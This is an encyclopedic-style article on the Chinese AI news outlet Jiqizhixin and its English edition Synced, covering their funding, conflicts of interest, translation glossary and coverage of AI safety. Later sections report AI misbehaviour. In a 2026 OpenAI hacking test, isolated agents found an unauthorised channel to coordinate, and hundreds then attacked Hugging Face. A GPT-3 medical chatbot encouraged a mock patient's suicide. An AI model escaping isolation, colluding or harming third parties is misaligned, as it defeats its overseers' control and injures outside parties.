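# Jiqizhixin (Synced): China's AI news outlet and its coverage of AI safety

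## The company, its funding and its readers

Jiqizhixin (机器之心) is a Beijing media company that reports on and explains artificial intelligence (AI), mainly for Chinese researchers, engineers and people in the industry. The last character of its name, *xin*, means both "heart" and "mind", so English versions differ. Marbridge Consulting's short business news notice *AI and Tech News Platform 'Synced' Completes RMB 7-digit Funding* (2017) translates the name as "Mind of the Machine", while Dealroom's start-up database entry *Jiqi Zhixin* uses "Heart of the Machine". The company also runs an English-language edition called Synced, but many writers in English use that name for the Chinese outlet too, so a figure given for "Synced" could refer to either.

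Jiqizhixin mostly publishes articles about new models and research, but it also publishes arguments about the dangers of AI, in which a few terms recur. Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. AI safety is the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. AI governance means the laws, standards, company policies and international agreements that guide how people build and use AI.

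Jiqizhixin was probably founded in March 2014. The best evidence for that date is Wizikey's *Synced*, a self-description in a media directory that uses "we" throughout and whose latest figures date from spring 2016. Preqin's *Beijing Jiqizhixin Technology Co., Ltd*, a profile in a database of private investments, also gives 2014. ChinaTalk's *The WeChat AI Field Guide*, from a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives 2015, as do two thin database entries, AI Ecosystem's *Jiqi Zhixin Companies* and FemTech Health's *Jiqi Zhixin Company*. The 2015 date may reflect a later registration of the legal company, but this is a guess. The self-description names no founder or chief executive. ChinaTalk names Yang Jing as the founder of the rival outlet AI Era but names nobody for Jiqizhixin.

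### How an article reaches its readers

Jiqizhixin publishes through an official account on the Chinese messaging app WeChat. Readers subscribe to the account and share its articles with friends and colleagues. ChinaTalk compares these accounts to Substack, the newsletter service, because anyone can open one and new articles appear in subscribers' feeds. Government bodies, state media, private media and companies all use them. WeChat often restricts comments, so a widely shared article may show little debate beneath it. ChinaTalk directs readers who want to see the debate to other sites, such as the question-and-answer forum Zhihu.

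The company also has its own website, and larger Chinese sites republish its work. In its self-description of about 2016, it called itself a key content provider to Tencent (the owner of WeChat), the search company Baidu, and ByteDance's news app Toutiao. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026), a guest commentary based on research during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, reports that mainstream sites regularly syndicate its work.

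Published audience figures count different things.

| Date | Figure | What it counts | Who gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2016 | Over 140,000 | Subscribers to the WeChat account | The company, via Wizikey |
| About 2016 | 22,000 a day | Average visits, with no channel specified | The company, via Wizikey |
| About 2016 | 30,000 a day | Page views on Baidu, Toutiao and other platforms combined | The company, via Wizikey |
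| Undated | 500,000 | Users on various platforms | AI Ecosystem |
| May 2026 | "Millions" | Followers of the WeChat account | AI Frontiers |

The 2026 figure is the best recent one, but it is imprecise because AI Frontiers applies the same phrase to both Jiqizhixin and AI Era and does not say who counted. Growth from 140,000 followers to a million or more in ten years is believable for an AI outlet in that decade. Follower counts are also a poor guide to how many people read a given article. In the commentary's sample of Chinese pieces about Western AI essays, drawn from many outlets, most had between 1,000 and 100,000 views. The Wizikey directory lists an "approx readership" of 102,967, but this figure should not be used to estimate the Chinese audience because it appears beside the English edition's address and the country "United States".

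Jiqizhixin follows research more closely than its nearest rivals do. ChinaTalk groups it with AI Era (新智元) and QbitAI (量子位) as accounts to follow for headlines. ChinaTalk says AI Era mixes repackaged stories from Western technology media with accessible explanations of new research, and does little original reporting. It describes QbitAI as also fairly accessible and attentive to popular trends, and recommends an article from it on how "vibe-coding", or programming by telling an AI what one wants, is changing Beijing's technology district. Jiqizhixin covers machine-learning research "much more closely than more generalist tech publications" and keeps a directory of AI models. But it also runs product news, including both of ChinaTalk's sample articles from it, one on Amazon's cloud service adding two Chinese models and the other on the launch of a research agent called Tongyi DeepResearch.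 For original business reporting, ChinaTalk recommends other outlets, including 36Kr and LatePost.

ChinaTalk doesn't break down who reads each account. In about 2016, the company listed its readers as executives of Chinese technology companies, scholars, investors, students and enthusiasts. If that is still true, an article about alignment in Jiqizhixin reaches some of the people who build AI systems, whom a larger general audience might not include.

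### Income and investors

Publishing is only part of Jiqizhixin's business. In 2017, Marbridge Consulting listed investment matching (introducing start-ups to investors), recruitment and support for international partnerships among Jiqizhixin's services. Preqin adds consulting and event management. Dealroom describes revenue from subscriptions, partnerships and sponsored content, but its entry is a weak source because it is undated and its English reads like machine translation. None of the three gives revenue figures, so the shares of revenue from articles, events and services are unknown.

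Some of Synced's clients and partners are large AI companies. In 2018, Synced announced that it was organising Tencent's academic and industrial conference in Stockholm, where seven of Tencent's business groups were to present. It also said it co-hosted a contest with Ant Financial, the payments company linked to Alibaba, for developers of small programs that run inside Ant's Alipay app.

The record of investment in Jiqizhixin is incomplete. In August 2017 Marbridge Consulting, summarising a report on the Chinese portal Sohu, wrote that 4Paradigm had reportedly taken an equity stake in the company. 4Paradigm is a Beijing company that sells machine-learning software to banks and telecommunications firms. IT Juzi, a Chinese database of technology investments, called the deal a strategic investment of seven digits in yuan, or very roughly $150,000 to $1.5 million at the time. 4Paradigm was also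 to give technical support and help Jiqizhixin create a new content product.

The same notice refers to a Marbridge headline of 22 February 2017 that named Toutiao as the lead investor in the earlier round. This is good evidence that the round took place, but it doesn't include the amount or any other participants.

Databases are the only available sources on the company's funding after 2017. FemTech Health lists the last round as a Series A (usually a start-up's first large round of venture capital) on 21 March 2019, and lists eight investors in all. Dealroom has three Series A entries without dates or amounts. Preqin also lists the company at Series A, with Legend Star, Comet Labs and 5Y Capital as current investors. Toutiao and 4Paradigm are not on Preqin's list. They may have sold their stakes, or the list may be incomplete. Including them would bring Preqin's total to five, still below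 FemTech Health's eight.

### Covering investors and clients

An outlet has a conflict of interest when it reports on a company whose money it depends on. Readers cannot tell whether praise reflects the company's merits or the outlet's interests, and they cannot notice a critical story that never ran. The problem is worse than usual in coverage of AI safety, because critical stories are likely to be about the companies that build AI, which also invest in outlets like Jiqizhixin and hire them to run conferences.

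Toutiao is the clearest example of an investor that Synced also covered. By the spring of 2017, Toutiao had led a funding round in Synced, was distributing its articles, and had named it the best specialist outlet of 2015. In May 2017, *1 Day Countdown* (2017), Synced's preview of its own conference, described Toutiao's news-writing bot, which had allegedly produced 457 reports on the Rio Olympics. The preview does not mention Toutiao's investment. It also describes 4Paradigm's software platform, but 4Paradigm's stake in Synced became public only three months later, so there may have been nothing to disclose.

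Synced continued to cover 4Paradigm after the deal. In *Trio of China's Big State Banks Invest in 4Paradigm AI*, Han (2018) reported on a new funding round and wrote that the company's training programme provided "a robust talent pipeline". That December, the business site EqualOcean reported a further round of 1 billion yuan at a valuation of about $1.2 billion. In that article, *4Paradigm Obtained Its Series C Funding of Over CNY 1 billion*, Fan Zhang (2018) cited Jiqizhixin's website as the source, so Jiqizhixin was supplying other media with financial news about one of its own shareholders.

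There is no documented case of an investor or client changing or stopping an article, and these ties alone are not evidence that it happened. Disclosing them would be easy, though. TechNode, another outlet that covers Chinese technology, has a published rule that it will note any payment or sponsorship "at the top of the article". Jiqizhixin has no known comparable public policy.

### The 2017 summit

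The company's conferences combine its editorial and commercial work. It held its first Global Machine Intelligence Summit in Beijing on 27 and 28 May 2017, with 32 presentations, 47 presenters, four panel discussions and a contest between people and a question-answering program from the search company Sogou. According to an event listing in The Beijinger, an early one-day ticket cost 888 yuan and a two-day pass bought on the day cost 2,218 yuan, with a limited number of free places.

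The first day was mostly technical, with talks on speech recognition, self-driving cars and learning from unlabelled data, and the second covered industry. The speakers included investors and well-known foreign researchers, such as Jürgen Schmidhuber, who co-invented a type of neural network then widely used for speech recognition, and the psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus. Synced's *8 Day Countdown* (2017), a preview of the programme, lists a Toutiao vice president, two co-founders of 4Paradigm and a partner at Comet Labs. The later preview adds a third 4Paradigm founder.

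Schmidhuber apparently did not discuss AI risk on stage, although it was relevant to his subject. According to Synced's *Jürgen Schmidhuber* (2017), he predicted that people would build systems as intelligent as primates in the coming years. He also extrapolated from the shrinking gaps between major events in the history of the universe to predict that the next one would come in 2030, and he expected AI eventually to replace humans in exploring space. The article reports no warning from him and does not add one.

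Stuart Russell is the more likely candidate. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, was to open the second day with a talk on the past, present and future of AI. According to the programme, he would "present the challenges of artificial intelligence". IJCAI (2017), a research conference held in Melbourne three months later, published the abstract of a talk in which he discussed long-term risks from superintelligent AI and argued that "a fundamental reorientation of the field is required". He wanted to replace systems that pursue whatever objective their designers write down with systems that remain uncertain about what people want, which is a proposal about alignment. He probably raised some of this in Beijing, but the programme's wording is too broad to confirm it.

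### Limits on what a private outlet publishes

Besides the influence of its investors, Jiqizhixin is subject to China's censorship system, as other private Chinese outlets are, though private ownership can leave more room for choice. At commercial print publications such as *Southern Weekend* and *Caijing*, according to Columbia Journalism Review, in-house censors had to approve every page before printing, but editors had more freedom to pursue the stories they thought important. Shixin Ivy Zhang, of the University of Nottingham Ningbo China, studied eight Chinese journalism start-ups and identified state media policy, the market and technology as main forces behind their business models. Neither source specifies what a private technology outlet may report about AI, and what such outlets publish in practice is a better guide than any written rule.

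The business and technology outlet 36Kr, for example, published a shortened translation of Zilan Qian's ChinaTalk article about AI companions in America and China. Qian found that the translation left out her comparison of the two countries' regulatory worries and her argument linking Chinese regulation to the falling birth rate. It also changed a reference to the "Great Firewall", the system that blocks foreign websites, to the "Great Wall". She attributed the cuts partly to political sensitivity and partly to length. Many Chinese articles about Western AI safety essays also soften or drop passages about China. AI Frontiers judged that individual writers and editors most likely chose to make these omissions, since the originals remain freely accessible in the country and some outlets report the sensitive passages openly.

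## How it translates and reports AI safety in Chinese

Jiqizhixin covers foreign research partly through compiled articles (编译), in which an editor translates a foreign text, shortens and rearranges it, and adds material for Chinese readers. In July 2017, Jiqizhixin (2017) wrote that it had been compiling technical blogs, papers and expert opinion for more than two years. It admitted that many of these texts were too specialised for its translators to get everything right.

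The editor starts by choosing a text, and speed matters. In January 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, published "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay on the dangers of advanced AI. According to AI Frontiers, Jiqizhixin's rival AI Era published a Chinese summary the next day. The editor then translates the passages worth keeping and cuts the rest, often including politically awkward ones. Next, the editor adds a headline and some context about the author and subject. AI Era described Amodei as "gentle and elegant" and wrote of a sword of Damocles hanging over people's heads. The finished article goes out on WeChat, and other sites may republish it.

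A full translation should keep the whole text in its original order, but editors sometimes cut passages from these too. The financial outlet Wall Street News (华尔街见闻) published a nearly complete translation of Amodei's essay that left out the paragraph singling out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. Original reporting is based on interviews, documents or events that an outlet's own journalists have followed up. Researchers can also supply articles about their own new papers, which they know best but want to look good. On a phone screen, all of these can look much like a compiled article, so it helps to check the byline and source credit.

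### The glossary

Jiqizhixin kept word lists because it translated the same technical terms repeatedly. Its translators shared one that they nicknamed the "red treasure book" (红宝书), and individual editors kept their own. Readers also wrote in about terms without a standard Chinese translation. One said that Jiqizhixin's translation of "differentiable boundary tree", from a paper by the AI lab DeepMind, was hard to understand without the English beside it. In July 2017 the company put 500 terms online and asked readers to correct them.

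According to its version history, Jiqizhixin's *Artificial-Intelligence-Terminology-Database* grew to 755 terms in 2018, 2,094 in 2021 and 2,442 in February 2022, the latest version listed. The first two versions mostly recorded terms that translators had come across at work. From the third version on, the company also drew on textbooks and asked specialists, including Zhou Zhihua, Li Hang and Li Mu, to settle disputed translations. All three have written well-known Chinese books on machine learning.

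Under the translation rules, translators look for an accurate Chinese version of a common term that readers will recognise, and they drop the English. For a rare term, they aim only for accuracy and usually keep the English alongside the Chinese. If a term has several meanings, they choose the translation by context. For example, "bias" becomes 偏置 when it means a number added inside a neural network, and 偏差 when it means a type of error.

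The specialists changed some of the company's earlier choices. In 2017 Jiqizhixin rejected the usual Chinese name for logistic regression, a standard statistical method, because it uses the word for "logic", which is not what "logistic" means. It also rejected the more exact 对数几率回归 ("log-odds regression") because too few readers knew it, and left "logistic" in English. *Section Machine Learning*, part of Jiqizhixin's later glossary, uses the log-odds name.

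AI safety terms are largely missing from the company's glossaries. The 2017 list has no entry for "alignment" or "safety". The later glossary's page of terms beginning with A, *Letter A*, still has no "alignment", though it includes "adversarial example" (对抗样本), an input designed to fool a model, and "adversarial training" (对抗训练), which teaches a model to resist such inputs. Timing probably explains most of this, since the 2022 version came out nine months before ChatGPT, when machine learning textbooks had little reason to cover alignment.

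Chinese researchers now use 对齐, literally "to line up", for alignment. *对齐的理论、技术与评估* (Ji, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a survey for a Chinese computational linguistics conference, defines it as making AI systems behave consistently with human intentions and values, which is broader than a definition based on intentions alone. Researchers don't all use the terms that Jiqizhixin's glossary recommends. The survey calls robustness 鲁棒性, which imitates the sound of "robust", although the glossary's specialists had found that term inelegant and recommended 稳健性.

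Other Chinese institutions have started to define the missing safety terms. A bilingual glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) defines "loss of control" (失控) as a situation in which either an AI system fails to operate according to the goals people expect, or people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene.

### One word for safety and security

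The most troublesome term is *anquan* (安全), an everyday word that means both safety (preventing accidental harm) and security (protection against attack). A translation guide from the Shenzhen Foreign Affairs Office gives "AI Safety" for 人工智能安全, "Model Security" for 模型安全 and "Data Security" for 数据安全. The Chinese noun is the same each time, and translators choose between the English words only by convention. A headline about 模型安全 could introduce an article about thieves stealing a model or one about a model harming its users.

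Zhao (2026), of Wuhan University, argues in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same") that Chinese engineers need separate words for "safety" and "security", which are both translated as *anquan*. Zhao starts with the British government's AI Safety Institute, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and criminal misuse. A Chinese article about the change has to explain the difference or print the English names.

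Zhao borrows a rule of thumb from the researchers Bloomfield and Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. The two often overlap. For example, a security failure can cause a crash if an attacker installs a fake software update that changes how a self-driving car detects obstacles. Engineers who use *anquan* for both may check the car for faults without asking who could tamper with it. Zhao proposes translating "security" as 安保 (*anbao*), a word already used for guarding people and buildings. Existing laws and standards would keep their names.

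Jiqizhixin's rule of choosing translations by context helps a translator who has the English text open more than it helps a reader who sees only *anquan*. Its rule for rare terms, which is to keep the English beside the Chinese, would work better for *anquan*, even though the word is very common.

### Four Western essays in Chinese

The best evidence on how Chinese outlets handle Western safety writing comes from an article in AI Frontiers. It examines 61 mainland Chinese sources on four texts that predict superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than people) within a few years, looking at how each source presented the text and what it left out.

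| Text | Subject | Chinese articles | Estimated total readership |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Situational Awareness", by Leopold Aschenbrenner | The case for a large American state project to stay ahead in AI | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang | How states might deter one another from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
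| "AI 2027", by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues | A scenario of an American and Chinese race to superintelligence | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
| "The Adolescence of Technology", by Dario Amodei | The main risks of powerful AI and possible defences | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

These totals cover every outlet in the sample. Jiqizhixin's share is unknown because the study gives no article count, readership figure or example for it. Some of the largest audiences were on Zhihu, where threads on "AI 2027" drew nearly 200,000 views and threads on Amodei's essay nearly 280,000.

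The study considers AI-focused WeChat accounts the best sources in its sample and names Jiqizhixin and AI Era as the leading examples. But AI Era's post on "AI 2027" printed a timeline with everything about China removed, so an article can count as high quality in this study and still lack a central part of the original.

Such cuts were common. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, a central theme of all four texts. The figure was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. One translation, by a recruitment firm, replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". The sources conveyed the arguments about losing control of AI much better, and these matter more to an engineer thinking about alignment. But a reader who never learns about the rivalry will find it harder to see why the texts express doubt that anyone will slow down.

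AI Frontiers also cites an earlier LessWrong post on how Chinese media first received "AI 2027". The post covered nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions from the first days after the scenario appeared in April 2025, and none came from Jiqizhixin. This is weak evidence that Jiqizhixin ignored the scenario, because the sample was small and covered only a few days. Several of the items gave the length of the 71-page scenario as 76 pages, which shows how quickly Chinese writers copy one another.

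Both surveys dealt with essays and scenarios, and neither examined how Jiqizhixin reports alignment experiments by Western laboratories, safety research by Chinese groups, or new laws. Its record on those subjects could be better or worse than on famous essays.

### The warnings of September 2026

On 6 September 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay called "An Alien Mind". He wrote that no laboratory's alignment and monitoring were good enough for it to keep scaling up models at top speed for long, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become normal. Two days later Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

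It is unclear whether Jiqizhixin covered either warning. Other Chinese outlets covered them quickly and at length. Huxiu's *AI十年内会杀死全人类？* (2026), republished from the WeChat account Zimu AI (字母AI), appeared on the evening of 9 September. It prints all seven of Coxon's resignation posts in Chinese, so readers can check the headline and summary against them.

In its headline, Jiqizhixin asks whether AI will kill all of humanity within ten years. Coxon gave a shorter deadline in his posts, writing that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone before the end of this decade. The ten-year period comes from a reply by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic. He said Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10%.

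The summary above the article makes a slightly stronger claim than the posts, which makes for a much better story. According to the summary, Coxon reported that many executives privately believe AI may kill everyone this decade. In the posts, he attributed that belief to the people building AI in general. He wrote only that he had heard executives and senior researchers express real fear in private.

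The article also adds news of the two companies' plans to go public, their latest models and Pachocki's essay. It compares the AI race to Ragnarok, the doom of the Norse gods, which Odin knew was coming and spent his time gathering warriors for. The comparison fits Coxon's point about Anthropic well, since he thought its staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first. It fits the rest of his posts less well, because he was still optimistic about coordination and thought an agreement between American laboratories to control the pace had become more feasible. That hope appears only in the translated posts, and the article ends on the idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy.

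China Newsweek's *27岁天才，突然辞职* ("27-year-old genius suddenly resigns", 2026) followed on 15 September. It opens with the company shares Coxon would have received if he had stayed two more months, then becomes much more technical. It describes a July test of hacking ability at OpenAI in which about 1,200 AI agents, which were supposed to be isolated, found an unauthorised place to leave messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The word *anquan* covers both the safety failure at OpenAI and the security breach at Hugging Face.

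Despite its gossipy headline, the China Newsweek article is careful and includes facts that make the story less frightening. The agents already had instructions to carry out hacking tasks, and OpenAI had switched off some of the protections it uses in its real products. Anthropic, which had similar incidents, blamed them mainly on its own testing errors and found no evidence that its models were pursuing goals of their own. The article also includes a caution from Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio that talk of what a model is "trying" to do is shorthand and doesn't imply human intentions.

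### Influence on the people who build AI

AI Frontiers argues that coverage like this can make AI safer. It cites Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation and has described how academics, journalists and company researchers in China absorb foreign debates and pass them on to regulators. Writers for Jiqizhixin and AI Era may therefore influence officials and important staff at Chinese AI companies. At the least, AI Frontiers argues, the coverage makes Chinese developers less likely to build very advanced systems without having heard that people could lose control of them.

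Jiqizhixin has contact with relevant people, including the textbook authors who worked on its glossary. But the glossary is only evidence that they cooperated on vocabulary, not that they took their views on safety from Jiqizhixin's articles.

Researchers who specialise in alignment already read English writing on AI safety, so one of Jiqizhixin's compiled articles may only save them time. Ji and colleagues, for example, cite the 2023 statement by hundreds of AI experts and public figures that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Jiqizhixin probably makes more difference to engineers and managers who work on other things and wouldn't read a long English essay about superintelligence.

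The main objection is that people can read an argument without accepting it. AI Frontiers describes the Chinese reception as serious and sympathetic, and 85% of its sources were neutral, meaning they took no position on the text. That is normal for a summary and reveals little about what the writer or readers believed. Chinese readers who gave opinions disagreed with one another. One Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner while the front of their car hangs over a cliff. In an earlier thread on "AI 2027", others dismissed the scenario as half science fiction and objected to its portrayal of China. The study examined media coverage, so it cannot show whether any Chinese company changed its tests, training or release decisions.

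Another objection, which the record partly supports, is that compiled articles favour whatever is new. "Situational Awareness" had a second wave of Chinese coverage about a year after publication because of the returns of its author's hedge fund. AI Era's next-day summary of Amodei's essay and Zimu AI's rapid article on Coxon also fit the pattern. But China Newsweek took a week and produced the more careful account of the July incident, so interest in a subject can outlast the first headline. The greater risk for safety research is that readers who depend on compiled articles may never hear of a failed replication or modest correction published six months after an alarming experiment, because it usually makes a weaker headline.

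On this evidence, Chinese coverage has probably made the idea of losing control of AI familiar to many people in the industry, and Jiqizhixin was well placed to help. The claim that it has changed how anyone builds models is still speculative.

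## The English edition and its articles on AI safety

Synced has published summaries of research papers, news about AI companies, interviews, market reports and a weekly newsletter. It calls itself an "AI Technology & Industry Review", and many of its articles assume some knowledge of machine learning. Its year-end articles from 2018 to 2020 credited its own reporters and an editor, Michael Sarazen, so it did more than translate the Chinese edition.

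Synced interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Richard Sutton, and put three questions to forty researchers and experts at the NeurIPS machine learning conference in December 2018. Its newsletter, "Synced Global AI Weekly", collected the main stories of the week. The issue of 25 August 2019 led with a record-sized AI chip, a new OpenAI language model and a driving dataset from Waymo. Synced aimed its reports more at business readers. One report, which it also sold on Amazon Kindle, surveyed how China used AI against COVID-19 and included 87 case studies.

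### From company news to research summaries

The earliest Synced article with a firm date is an interview with Toutiao's chief scientist, Lei Li, about machine-written news, from 28 February 2017 (Synced, 2017). Synced probably started a little earlier, since an undated post about Tencent's plan to release its Angel computing platform as open source "in early 2017" seems to have been written in 2016.

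In 2018 Synced published a lot of Chinese business news. It reported that the computer vision company SenseTime had raised $620 million only 50 days after closing a $600 million round, and that the robot maker UBTECH had raised $820 million. Some of this was original reporting. In August, Synced found an entry in China's company register showing that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had set up a business in Shanghai.

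This kind of coverage seems to have faded after early 2021. In August 2026, the newest post in Synced's industry section was a story about 5G forecasts, apparently from early 2021, and the newest in its community news section was from about October 2021.

The articles known from 2025 are all about research, mostly from Chinese companies. Synced's *DeepSeek Signals Next-Gen R2 Model* (2025) appeared on 11 April, and Synced's *DeepSeek Unveils DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025), about a model that writes mathematical proofs, on 30 April. The aggregator aiflow also lists an article on a training method from the video company Kwai. Two more followed in June and one on 14 August. Synced therefore published at least six articles in about four months, or roughly one every three weeks.

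Synced's *ByteDance Introduces Astra* (24 June 2025) is a good example of these summaries. Astra is a navigation system for indoor robots with two models. One works out where the robot is and where it has to go, which it can do fairly slowly. The other plans the next stretch of the route and has to react quickly to obstacles. ByteDance's researchers trained the second model with a penalty for routes that come too close to obstacles, which reduced collisions. The article is detailed and ends with a list of Astra's weaknesses, such as getting lost in places that look alike. But it quotes no outside expert and doesn't mention that ByteDance's Toutiao had invested in Jiqizhixin.

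The latest Synced article with a known date is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (14 August 2025). It covers the same paper as *Researchers from PSU and Duke introduce “Multi-Agent Systems Automated Failure Attribution”* (2025), published two months earlier. Synced claims an audience of over 2 million "global AI enthusiasts" in the June article and over 1.5 million in the August one. Neither number is probably a careful count, since a loss of half a million readers in two months is unlikely.

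The website was still accepting comments in 2026. One comment under the August article mentions DeepSeek V4 Pro, and Ding's *ChinAI Newsletter* covered the release of DeepSeek V4 on 27 April 2026. However, many of the article's 237 comments advertise things like video tools and online casinos, so they are poor evidence that anyone was still running the site. Without a later article or a notice of closure, there is too little evidence to call Synced either active or closed.

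It is also unclear how many English readers Jiqizhixin reaches through social media. The August article gives a contact address at jiqizhixin.com, so the two editions still shared staff or at least an email system.

### The interview with Brian Tse

Synced's fullest known article on AI safety is *2020 in Review With Brian Tse*, an interview from January 2021. Tse was then a policy affiliate of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI and also worked with the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. He later headed Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. The interview was part of a year-end series in which guests gave their views on the best recent technology, the most promising one and the field's biggest challenge. Other guests included Jürgen Schmidhuber and an executive of the company Navier. Tse's interview covered safety at length because he chose to talk about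 it.

Tse thought the biggest challenge was to find a successor to deep learning that would be safer, more robust and easier to interpret. His main criticism was that most AI research assumes "a fixed, known objective to be optimized". In ordinary deep learning, developers write a loss function, a formula that assigns a penalty to each type of error, and training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. If the formula penalizes all wrong labels equally, calling a person a gorilla counts as no worse than confusing two breeds of dog. Tse cited Google's image software, which did label people as gorillas, as an example of what this approach leads to. He also blamed fixed objectives for social media platforms' pursuit of clicks and for added dangers to food delivery workers.

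He then recommended Stuart Russell's proposal for machines that are uncertain about what people want and try to find out, citing Russell's book *Human Compatible*. An example with invented numbers shows why this could make a machine more careful. Suppose a household robot finds a pile of old papers. It estimates a 60% chance that its owner wants them gone, in which case throwing them out is worth 10 points, and a 40% chance that the owner needs them, in which case it is worth −20. Throwing them out has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. If the robot asks first and throws them out only when told to, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 = 6, minus a small penalty for bothering the owner. The robot therefore asks, whereas one with tidiness as its fixed objective would have no reason to.

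The calculation depends on the owner giving a useful answer and on the robot having considered the right possibilities. A robot that is confident but wrong won't ask the owner. Tse didn't discuss these problems, and Synced printed his views without questions or replies from anyone else.

The most interesting part for English readers curious about China is one sentence about Andrew Yao, the Turing Award winner at Tsinghua University. According to Tse, Yao endorsed a principle similar to Russell's at the World AI Conference in 2020 and encouraged work on probability theory and game theory. This is useful evidence that a very senior Chinese computer scientist took the idea seriously, but it is second-hand and leaves out Yao's own words and whether anyone in China disagreed.

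Tse also recommended several lines of research. One used causal influence diagrams, which are drawings of a decision problem with arrows from causes to effects. Researchers can use them to work out what an AI system has an incentive to observe or change. Suppose a system that recommends news earns a reward for clicks. If arrows run from its recommendations to the reader's opinions, and from those opinions to clicks, the system may have an incentive to change them. Synced twice misprinted "causal" as "casual", which could have made the method harder to look up.

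Another recommendation was a paper by Rohin Shah and colleagues comparing assistance with reward learning. In reward learning, a system first estimates what a person wants and then acts on the estimate. In assistance, learning and acting happen together, so the system can do the safe part of a job now and put off the rest until it has asked the person. In simple experiments, Shah and colleagues found that assistive agents behaved in desirable ways that reward-learning agents could not.

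The third was Safety Gym, a set of simulated environments for systems that learn by trial and error. It measures how well they keep to safety limits during training, when they are still making mistakes. Dario Amodei, whose later essay on the dangers of AI was widely summarised in Chinese, was one of its authors.

This was a reasonable reading list for January 2021, but it is now dated. Tse also hoped for progress from Bayesian methods, which track uncertainty explicitly, but warned that results might take decades. The leading models of 2026 are still deep learning systems. Much current safety work involves testing and monitoring large language models, which Tse mentioned mainly for their usefulness and for risks like misinformation and phishing.

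### The "Artificial Intelligence Failures" lists

Synced published at least four yearly lists of AI failures, starting in December 2017. *2018 in Review* came out on 10 December 2018, *2019 in Review* on 19 December 2019, and *2020 in Review* on 1 January 2021. In June 2026, *2020 in Review* was still the newest list under Synced's "AI Failures" tag. Synced wrote in each list that it didn't want to belittle AI research and hoped people could build better systems by looking at what had gone wrong.

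The most serious entry is about the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Synced reported that the car's sensors had detected the woman but its software took no action. Uber's self-driving mode also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car.

The 2020 list includes a medical chatbot that the French company Nabla built with OpenAI's GPT-3 model. During a test, a mock patient asked whether to commit suicide, and the chatbot answered, "I think you should." Nabla concluded that the model was too unpredictable to talk to real patients. This is close to what people now call an alignment failure, since the model wrote fluent text that went against what its developers wanted. Synced treated it as an odd story, one of ten on the list, and didn't use the word "alignment."

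Synced uses "failure" very loosely in these lists. They include biased systems, such as an Amazon recruiting tool that marked down applications containing the word "women". They also include crimes in which the AI worked as its users intended. In 2019, criminals used AI to imitate an executive's voice and tricked a British energy company into transferring €220,000. Three of the ten entries for 2020 are business decisions: Walmart dropped its shelf-scanning robots, a self-driving truck company closed, and Uber shut its AI laboratory. Synced also listed a runaway airport catering cart for 2019, while admitting that the cart contained no AI.

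The lists are therefore not a reliable measure of whether AI was becoming more dangerous. Synced always chose ten items, partly for entertainment, and gave a fatal crash the same rank as a camera that mistook a referee's bald head for a football. The lists also cover only past events, so a reader would learn a good deal about accidents, bias and misuse, but nothing about why some researchers feared losing control of much more capable systems.

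The articles contain some Chinese stories that an English reader could easily have missed. In 2018, cameras in Ningbo identified the businesswoman Dong Mingzhu as a jaywalker after detecting her face in a bus advertisement. A researcher at the Chinese company CloudWalk told Synced that the system probably did not check whether a face belonged to a live person. Two years later, a video spread of a man lifting his 94-year-old mother to a bank's face recognition camera. Synced connected it to new State Council guidelines on helping older people use digital services.

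### Later work on failures among AI agents

The paper that Synced covered twice in 2025 is also relevant to safety, although Synced presented it as a way to make software more reliable. Researchers from Penn State, Duke and other institutions studied teams of AI agents that fail at a task. They wanted an AI model to identify from the record of the agents' work which agent made the decisive mistake, and at which step. They collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems and had people mark the agent and step at fault.

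The researchers tried three methods, mainly using OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model could read the whole record at once, go through it one step at a time, or repeatedly divide it in half and choose the half with the error. For a 64-step record, the first method takes one judgement, the second up to 64, and the third six. Going step by step gives the model more chances to make a mistake. If it judges each step correctly 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it has about a 36% chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake.

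The best single method identified the right agent only about 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. These results are for older models and shouldn't be applied to current ones. The problem has become more important, as the OpenAI test with about 1,200 agents showed in July 2026. The article's praise for "groundbreaking contributions" should be read with caution because it appeared in a column where researchers present their own work.

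### What English readers learn about the Chinese debate

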